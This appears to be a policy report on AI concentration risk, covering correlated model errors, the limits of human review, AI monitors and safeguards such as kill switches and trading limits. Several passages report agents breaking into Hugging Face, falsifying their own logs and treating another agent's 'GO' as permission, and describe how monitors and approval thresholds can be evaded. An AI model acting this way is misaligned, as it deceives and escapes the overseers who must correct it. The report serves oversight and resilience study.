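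The outage disrupted thousands of flights, as well as work at large banks, US federal agencies, factories and ports. The best measurements come from hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet connections of 2,232 US hospitals that use the same brand of patient-record software and detected disruptions at 759 (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients' care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58 per cent of the outages they timed ended within six hours, and about 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

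A few servers would have failed that day anyway, but failures of one type of data connection rose from about six a day to 128, so very few were coincidental. A server that stops responding does not prove that a patient went without care, however. Repairs were slow because technicians needed direct access to each crashed machine.

AI may make such accidents more common even if no general AI ever appears. AI tools help people find flaws in software, which suppliers then have to fix with updates. The Bank of England expects financial firms to need more frequent updates, which can themselves cause disruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). If one update in 5,000 has a serious fault, a supplier that sends updates weekly will cause a serious failure about every 96 years, while a supplier that sends them daily will cause one about every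 14 years.

### The loss of one payments company

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American insurers, doctors and pharmacies. In 2024 criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes the company as a single point of failure for thousands of healthcare providers and pharmacies. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions* reports that patients waited longer for care and medicines, and that some had to pay for treatment themselves because insurers' payments were late.

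Late payments can quickly endanger a financially sound clinic, even if its own computers are working normally. Suppose a clinic spends $900,000 a month on wages, rent and supplies, and has $400,000 in the bank. If insurers stop paying, the clinic runs out of money in 13 days, although they owe it more than enough to cover its costs.

The attack exposed the data of close to 195 million patients. That widely quoted figure does not measure how many people received care late.

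### How concentrated is the supply?

Financial regulators have counted suppliers more carefully than most. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the top three suppliers of AI models received 44 per cent of the mentions when UK financial firms named their model suppliers in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The Bank of England put the top three suppliers' share at 73 per cent for cloud services and 33 per cent for data. These are shares of mentions, so a supplier behind one minor chatbot could count as much as one behind a bank's whole payment system.

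A newer international survey, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found even heavier use of a few companies, with 76 per cent of financial firms using OpenAI's models and 57 per cent using Google's. At least 33 per cent must therefore use both, so they could have an alternative if one fails. But the top three cloud companies served more than 80 per cent of the industry. Nearly half of the regulators surveyed also used OpenAI, so an outage there could disrupt a bank and its supervisor at the same time.

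A bank can use AI heavily without depending on it heavily. If it loses the program that summarises its meetings, for example, it can carry on working. The Financial Stability Board found little use of generative AI in critical functions, and UK firms rated only 12 per cent of their foundation-model uses as highly material. Those findings date from 2024, and a bank's dependence can grow even if it keeps the same supplier, because its staff may use the same model for more tasks.

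A second supplier may also offer less protection than it seems to, because large technology companies increasingly sell models, cloud services and chips together, and two competing models may run on the same cloud. Some firms avoid depending on one cloud by using several at once, as the payments company Form3 does, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. A bank can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal settings, and run it on its own machines.

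Britain now supervises nine suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. They include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add some, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The supervision covers only the suppliers' important services to finance, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Regulators can therefore see which suppliers two banks share without learning whether a hospital or defence contractor relies on them too. The surveys have the same gap, so the evidence for dependence across all three fields is much weaker than for dependence within finance.

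### Do different models make different mistakes?

A hospital might ask one company's model to check another's work. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

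More accurate models had more of their errors in common. Having the same developer increased this overlap by only about two to seven percentage points. Ross and colleagues found similar results in their trading experiments.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline to test 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, it took into account how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers as each other. On the paper's scale, 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns scored about 0.17, and pairs with the least similar patterns about 0.09.

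Tieman and Markou compared the writing by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. A hospital could use a similar test to choose a second model, although the relationship was modest. However, when almost every model gives the same wrong answer, their scale treats much of that agreement as expected, even though this is the worst kind of mistake for a hospital that wants a second opinion.

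Computer code has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. More encouragingly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI can make programmers' conventions more uniform while their ways of solving problems stay varied. But if those conventions include using the same ready-made code, one flaw in it could affect thousands of otherwise different programs.

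Shared models can also exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent received none. Presumably, some of those applicants were unsuited to the job and were rightly rejected.

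Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics exaggerate the harm from shared algorithms, and doubt that they make this kind of exclusion more likely. That doubt is reasonable in hiring, because employers have about the same number of jobs to fill whichever software they use. A shared model may mostly change who gets those jobs. But if an outage cuts every hospital off from its records, the care that patients miss does not go to anyone else.

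### From a model update to a military alert

The following chain is hypothetical. It starts with an ordinary mistake by a company whose AI model works for banks, insurers and government departments.

| Step | What has to be true | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer releases a new version that mistakes many ordinary payments for fraud | Many banks adopt it at about the same time, and nobody's tests reveal the fault | The developer tries it on a few customers first, or some banks keep the old version |
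| 2. Banks halt a large share of payments | The model can block a payment without a person's approval | Older fraud software takes over, or staff release the payments |
| 3. Hospitals cannot confirm that patients have insurance | Premiums fail to arrive, and insurers' software automatically marks the policies as lapsed | Insurers allow extra time to pay, or hospitals treat patients first and check later |
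| 4. A government concludes that a hostile state is attacking | Officials do not know the cause, already suspect an enemy and feel they must act soon | The developer admits its mistake, or officials wait for evidence |

The first step closely resembles the CrowdStrike update. The second step is less likely today, because few banks let AI agents handle payments. But 58 per cent of the firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed were at least testing AI to detect fraud, and a fraud detector needs only the power to block a payment.

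The third step looks doubtful because insurers rarely have to cancel a policy on the day a payment is late. But the failure could reach hospitals directly if insurers used the same faulty model to answer hospitals' questions about cover. Those answers could go wrong at the same moment as the payments, and extra time to pay would then make no difference.

The last step is the most speculative. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted US federal agencies without leading to a military response, and a government can suspect an attack without retaliating. But it may take a long time to learn what happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that the agents were its own. A government whose analysts used the faulty model to investigate might take even longer, or get a confident wrong answer.

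The whole chain is therefore unlikely, but a country could suffer serious harm without reaching the last step. Several days of halted payments would be a crisis even if hospitals and generals acted sensibly.

### Separate systems, paper records and quick repairs

Banks, hospitals and armed forces still run many separate systems, which limits how far a fault can spread. Two-thirds of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues checked showed no disruption from the CrowdStrike update. Armed forces also keep some of their most sensitive systems on closed networks, where an outage at an outside company should have little effect. A closed network offers less protection against a mistake that a model learned in training, because the copy of the model inside the network will make the same mistake.

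Institutions can also go back to working by hand. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware attack infected 34 hospital trusts in England. It also disrupted 46 uninfected trusts, some of which had taken precautions or shared systems with infected ones. Staff reported blood results by hand and wrote notes on paper, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. Care continued, but hospitals cancelled appointments.

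Paper records work better as a backup for a day than for a month. When a successful attack forces a hospital to use its emergency procedures, they last more than 24 days on average and cost $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Tully and colleagues add that hospitals are often poorly prepared for these procedures and that medical errors become more likely.

Organisations also tend to plan their fallbacks as if everyone else will be working normally. Suppose a hospital checks 600 patients' insurance each day. If each check takes ten minutes by telephone, the hospital needs 100 hours of staff time, or about 13 people. An insurer can probably answer one hospital's calls, but if every hospital rings on the same morning, most will wait in a queue, especially if the insurer has already replaced its telephone staff with AI. Breeden argued in her June speech that authorities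 should expect more disruptions that hit many firms together, and asked whether the most important firms need completely separate backup systems.

The most persuasive reply is that a shared model can be easier to repair. A company that runs its own model can restore the previous version for all its customers at once, without sending a technician to each machine. If 1,000 banks used 1,000 different programs, each fault would need its own diagnosis and fix. Open-weight models lose some of this advantage, because each bank that runs its own copy has to replace that copy itself.

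Repairing a faulty model does not undo the errors it has already made. If a model wrongly blocks 2,000 payments an hour and the developer restores the old version after three hours, staff still have 6,000 payments to sort out. At 20 minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work. Similarly, a researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on the evening of the first day, but the disruption to hospitals continued over the next week.

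A fault in an AI model may also be harder to notice than the one in CrowdStrike's update, which crashed computers. A model that began to misread one type of document would keep producing plausible answers, and an institution that checked them with a similar model might find nothing wrong.

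## Can human supervisors catch the errors?

Institutions usually respond to the risk of plausible but wrong AI decisions by promising that a person will check them. The check works only if that person has the time, information and competence to judge the decision, the authority to change it, and a reason to object.

Each of these can fail even when a rule requires a person to approve the decision. Cigna's doctors had about a second per claim. The staff on call at OpenAI saw an alert about agents using a message board, but did not know enough to realise they should stop the run. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too little training to question their software. The nurse who assessed Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas had no authority over Dobbs's hours of care, because the state had given that decision to an algorithm.

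A reason to object is the easiest of the five to overlook. Suppose a reviewer thinks a refusal has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Objecting means 20 minutes of extra work and perhaps a missed target. Approving the refusal has no consequences for the reviewer unless the patient appeals, which few do, and somebody traces the mistake back to the reviewer.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take 33,333 hours a day, which requires about 4,170 reviewers working eight-hour days. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 70 per cent of those, 3,000 errors a day still go undetected.

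Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to 1 per cent of the 990,000 correct decisions, they add 9,900 errors while removing 7,000. In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about 0.7 per cent of the correct decisions. However, the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, since paying a doubtful claim is usually less serious than refusing a sick patient.

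An institution could instead review only the riskiest 5 per cent, or 50,000 decisions a day. The result depends on how many of the 10,000 errors are among them.

| What people review | Reviewers needed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 2 minutes each, catching 70% | 4,170 | 3,000 |
| 5% chosen at random, for 2 minutes each, catching 70% | 208 | 9,650 |
| The riskiest 5%, containing 80% of the errors, for 2 minutes each, catching 70% | 208 | 4,400 |
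| The same 5%, for 10 minutes each, catching 90% | 1,042 | 2,800 |

The last arrangement uses a quarter of the staff and still does better than full review, but only because the ranking finds 80 per cent of the errors. A program can probably flag an unusually large payment or a rare diagnosis, but it is much less likely to flag a mistake the system made with high confidence. The Arkansas algorithm, for example, coded cerebral palsy wrongly for hundreds of people, and nothing in its calculations would have marked those cases as doubtful.

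Reviewers could test the ranking by also checking 1,000 decisions a day, chosen at random from the 950,000 that otherwise go unreviewed. Normally about two would be wrong. If a faulty update raised the error rate in that group to 2 per cent, about 20 would be wrong. Checking the sample would correct almost none of the errors, but it would show reviewers that the ranking had stopped working.

### Doctors with faulty advice

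The 70 per cent catch rate is hypothetical, and real rates vary a great deal. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

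After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the sound advice had the same effect in both groups, the loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

Seeing an AI system's sources doesn't always stop doctors from accepting its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

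The sources mattered most when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and a doctor already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support for it in a source. But a citation evidently makes both good and bad advice more persuasive. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of it.

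Two studies of pathologists had more mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 AI-assisted estimates of whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from a right answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such changes more common, but it made the estimates less accurate.

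Supervision worked much better in a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings but misled pathologists into adopting its error in only 12, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). This may be because pathologists can check a diagnosis against visible features of the tissue, whereas a suggested number can more easily sway a percentage estimated by eye.

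### Are soldiers better at resisting bad advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

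People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot. But these figures include changes in response to good advice, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better.

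In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Across all trials with the easier aircraft, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjustment for other differences.

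Military training is a plausible explanation, but the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

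Training did not seem to reduce the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, which both groups did in about 45 per cent of trials. This mistake can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

More accurate software can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision checks 240 in an eight-hour day. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the reviewer will see two or three errors a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer will see an error about once every 42 working days, and will have to notice it after approving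 nearly 10,000 sound decisions.

### When does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the evidence, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. That second difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

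The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team used the same experimental design for both kinds of task.

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
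| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. The dermatologists seem to fit this pattern. CORA alone was right on 87.5 per cent of the questions that three doctors rated. With its help, the doctors were right on 82.6 per cent, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

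This is bad news for supervising a general AI, which would often be better at the task than its supervisors. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and supervisors are also there to prevent rare, catastrophic errors. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one mistaken missile launch may be well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues also covered only studies published up to June 2023, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Other ways of dividing the work might do better.

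Feedback may help supervision work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies. When participants saw an explanation of the AI's advice and then learned whether their decisions were right, the person and the AI together tended to outperform either alone. When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The pattern is tentative because few of the experiments gave feedback, and the comparison did not come from deliberately varying it.

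If feedback matters, supervision should work better in jobs where supervisors learn how decisions turned out. A trader finds out within minutes whether an order lost money. An insurance reviewer seldom learns what happened to a patient after a refusal, and an officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. An employer could supply some of the missing feedback by fully investigating a sample of decisions and telling reviewers which ones they got wrong.

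### Do supervisors lose their skill?

Even a competent supervisor may become less skilled after years of relying on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without the AI.

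The study covered 1,443 procedures and measured an outcome that matters to patients, because doctors who miss these growths lose a chance to prevent cancer. But it was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and each period lasted only three months.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI.

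| Procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among the less experienced doctors while they were using the AI, and it did not clearly last once the AI was gone. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a real decline, since the margin of error runs from a small improvement to a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headlines, and it remains unclear whether AI causes doctors to lose skill in colonoscopy.

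Neither study followed people who had never done the job without AI. An institution that replaces most of its claims reviewers will eventually have supervisors who have never decided a claim themselves and so never developed the skill.

### Does a human check excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. The rules rely on people to catch errors, which he says they mostly cannot do. The promise of a human check then makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. When the algorithm goes wrong, he says, the front-line supervisor gets the blame instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

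Blaming the reviewer for missed errors can be unfair. On the earlier figures, a reviewer who sees 240 decisions a day and catches 70 per cent of the errors will still approve about 165 wrong decisions in a working year of 230 days. Each has the reviewer's name on it, although the employer chose the workload and the software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the principle that people should answer for a harm only if they knew of the risk and could control it. A hurried reviewer may not meet either condition.

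One reply is that removing the human supervisor would be worse. The reviewers in the example miss 3,000 errors a day but stop 7,000. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, doctors approved many of the requests that the first stage had held back, so patients would have been worse off without those doctors.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to scrutinise their case. He is not proposing to keep the algorithm and remove the person. The disagreement is partly about what an institution would do if it could no longer point to a human check. Green is right that the check does harm if the institution would otherwise drop the algorithm, but even a weak check is better than none if it would run the algorithm anyway. Banks under pressure to automate seem more likely to keep the algorithm,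 while a public agency that has to defend its choice in court might drop it. In either case, it would be useful to test supervisors before deployment by slipping known errors into their work. Legal duties of oversight could require such tests.

### Can AI watch AI?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden of the Bank of England said it was "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve every agent action, and suggested that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. The Financial Stability Board had reached a similar conclusion in draft guidance nearly three weeks earlier, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The board noted that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If each of 300 steps is right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of tasks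 will contain at least one mistake, and a supervisor who sees only the final result may miss it.

One solution is for people to approve rules instead of individual decisions. The draft guidance describes a large bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and a team of analysts approves each one before the bank uses it. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20 per cent in half a year, though the agent may not be the only cause. This gives people time to think, but a bad rule they miss affects every payment it covers. For agents that handle customers' money, the board also recommends human approval of transactions above a set value.

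The board also suggests having AI systems monitor the agents and alert people when something looks wrong. Suppose a monitor checks the million daily decisions in the earlier example, catching 90 per cent of the 10,000 errors and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the correct decisions. People then have 28,800 alerts to review, which takes 600 reviewers at ten minutes per alert. If they recognise 90 per cent of the real errors among the alerts, about 1,900 errors get through in total, fewer than when 4,170 people reviewed everything.

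Now suppose the monitor shares half of the first system's errors because both learned from similar data. It catches 90 per cent of the other 5,000 errors and none of the shared ones, so about 5,950 errors get through. The number of alerts falls from 28,800 to 24,300, which a manager might mistake for an improvement in the system.

In one trial, doctors did better with help from a monitor that did not share the AI's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, and a green, amber or red light for each case based on ratings by three AI models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the extra information (confidence interval 1.4 to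 13.9).

But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same natural errors. A monitor that catches planted errors could therefore do much worse on natural ones, so an institution should test it on both.

An agent might also mislead its monitor. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in their own logs, and one treated another agent's "GO" as permission. A monitor that reads only what an agent writes about itself would have accepted the false entries and the supposed permission. It would be more reliable if it checked records that the agent cannot change, such as the bank's own list of payments, and read the original documents instead of the agent's summary.

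These precautions would matter more for a general AI. A weaker model checking it might have different blind spots but be unable to follow what it was doing, while an equally capable model could follow it but would probably share more of its errors.

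## What can stop an autonomous system in time?

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Over about 45 minutes, its software made more than 4 million trades in response, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The software had no intelligence, but it acted faster than the people watching it could work out what was wrong.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that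 had once switched on Power Peg, so on 1 August the eighth server started running it again, without a working counter to stop it.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem while the software was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

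The most useful missing check would have compared the orders entering the system with the orders leaving it. This would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, because 212 orders could not justify millions of trades. A working loss or position limit would have been nearly as good. Knight's unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

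Senior staff at Knight Capital could see the positions growing on a screen, but the screen did not show the limits, and Knight had no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight already had the technology for an automatic shutdown, which it used for some strategies in one trading group. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

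### Eight safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | An action would exceed a fixed cap on size, loss or type | That action, whatever the AI's reasons for it | The cap covers each action but not the total |
| Approval threshold | An action is above a set value or level of risk | The action, until a person approves it | The agent splits a large action into small ones, or the reviewer approves everything |
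| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crosses a line | All activity, for a set time | Harm builds up too slowly to cross the line |
| Kill switch | A person or another system decides to stop the AI | The AI, until someone restarts it | Nobody knows when to use it, or another copy keeps running |
| Narrow permissions | The agent tries to use something outside its authorised scope | Access to that tool, account or data | The agent finds a password that gives it wider access |
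| Delay or reversal | The agent takes an action of a chosen kind | The effects of mistakes that people notice in time | The action cannot wait, or nobody can undo it |
| Staged autonomy | The system reaches the end of a trial stage | Wider use of a system with a poor record | Serious faults are too rare to appear in the trial |
| Independent fallback | The main system fails, or someone stops it | The loss of an essential service | The fallback has the same fault, or staff have not practised using it |

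Knight had a hard limit that failed in the way the table describes. It capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but not how many orders the software could send. Limits on individual agents have a similar weakness. If 1,000 agents can each lose £10,000, together they can lose £10 million. An approval threshold also needs to apply to total payments. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for payments above £10,000 could send £50,000 as six smaller payments, perhaps only because it has learned that small payments go through faster.

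A delay reduces harm by giving people time to cancel a mistake. In the formula from the start of the report, harm depended on *T*, the number of days until somebody stops the process. If each decision takes effect only after *D* days, and people can cancel it until then, the harm becomes

*H = r × q × h × (T − D)*

or zero if *D* is longer than *T*. An insurer that wrongly refuses 200 requests a day and notices after three days will have harmed 600 patients. If refusals take effect two days after the decision, it will have harmed 200. The insurer should delay only refusals, because a delayed approval would keep patients waiting for care.

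How well staged autonomy works depends on how much a trial can reveal. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Utah's doctors plan to check 1,250 of the renewals made by Doctronic's software in each group of medicines. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 400. Knight also introduced its new code in stages, a few servers at a time. But the stock exchange programme it was written for did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show what would happen when real orders arrived.

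Permissions should cover whom an agent can message as well as what it can use. Suppose each agent that reads a bad instruction has a 10 per cent chance of following it and passing it on. If every message has five readers, each agent that passes it on persuades 0.5 others on average, and the instruction soon dies out. With 20 readers, the average is two, and the number of agents following the instruction can double with every round. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses this kind of model to argue that making an AI harder to mislead is not enough if its messages reach many others.

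### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. One popular design took more than four minutes to make a decision, even in its fastest configuration. Researchers had released working code for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

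A commercial product based on one of these designs might still have such controls. None of the seven releases could place a real order, so a firm would first have to connect the software to a broker, which might apply its own limits.

To find out what could happen without these controls, Wang and Saxena gave three recent models a series of trading decisions. When a decision included an unconfirmed headline with bad news about the company, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything they held. Without a headline, Luna did not trade, while DeepSeek often sold if the price had fallen sharply and the shares it held had lost value.

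Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed these patterns, trading one stock with a constant true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and sold all its shares in a single order. When the price fell below $100, other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap.

That rate explains why the agents' speed mattered. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, buyers absorb them at about $97.50. If 400 agents sell the same number in four minutes, or 500 a second, the price has to fall to about $93.75. In the simulation it fell further, partly because each sale moved the price more when the market was already volatile.

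The table gives the average of the deepest falls over 50 runs, with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek did.

| Controls | False headline | Large sale by someone else | Crash that started elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents that need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
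| Agents with an automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with hard limits and an automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena defined a crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. One false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, whichever model the agents followed. The outside crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent without any false news, but this effect depended on the model. Gemini's pattern deepened the crash only to 10.8 per cent, and Luna's made no difference.

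The automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. Neither control required interpreting the news or waiting for the model. Together they prevented the agents from causing or deepening a crash.

The pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did much worse. It did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline and 200 or 400 agents. In the simulated version, the price could not move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average falls to $96.80, which puts the lower limit at $91.96, just below the price. If the price had fallen to $92 in one minute,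 the limit would have been about $94.24, and the price would have hit it. Agents that take four minutes to think can therefore cause a large fall that is too gradual to trigger the pause.

The action a limit triggers matters as much as the level at which it is set. A rule that sells an investor's shares after a loss can protect that investor but crash the market if everyone uses it. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit that stopped trading with one that sold the agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale lowered the price and pushed more agents past their limits.

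A drawback of the automatic halt is that it also stops trading when there is no shock. In an hour without one, it did so an average of 0.6 times with agents that followed DeepSeek and 2.4 times with those that followed Gemini. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

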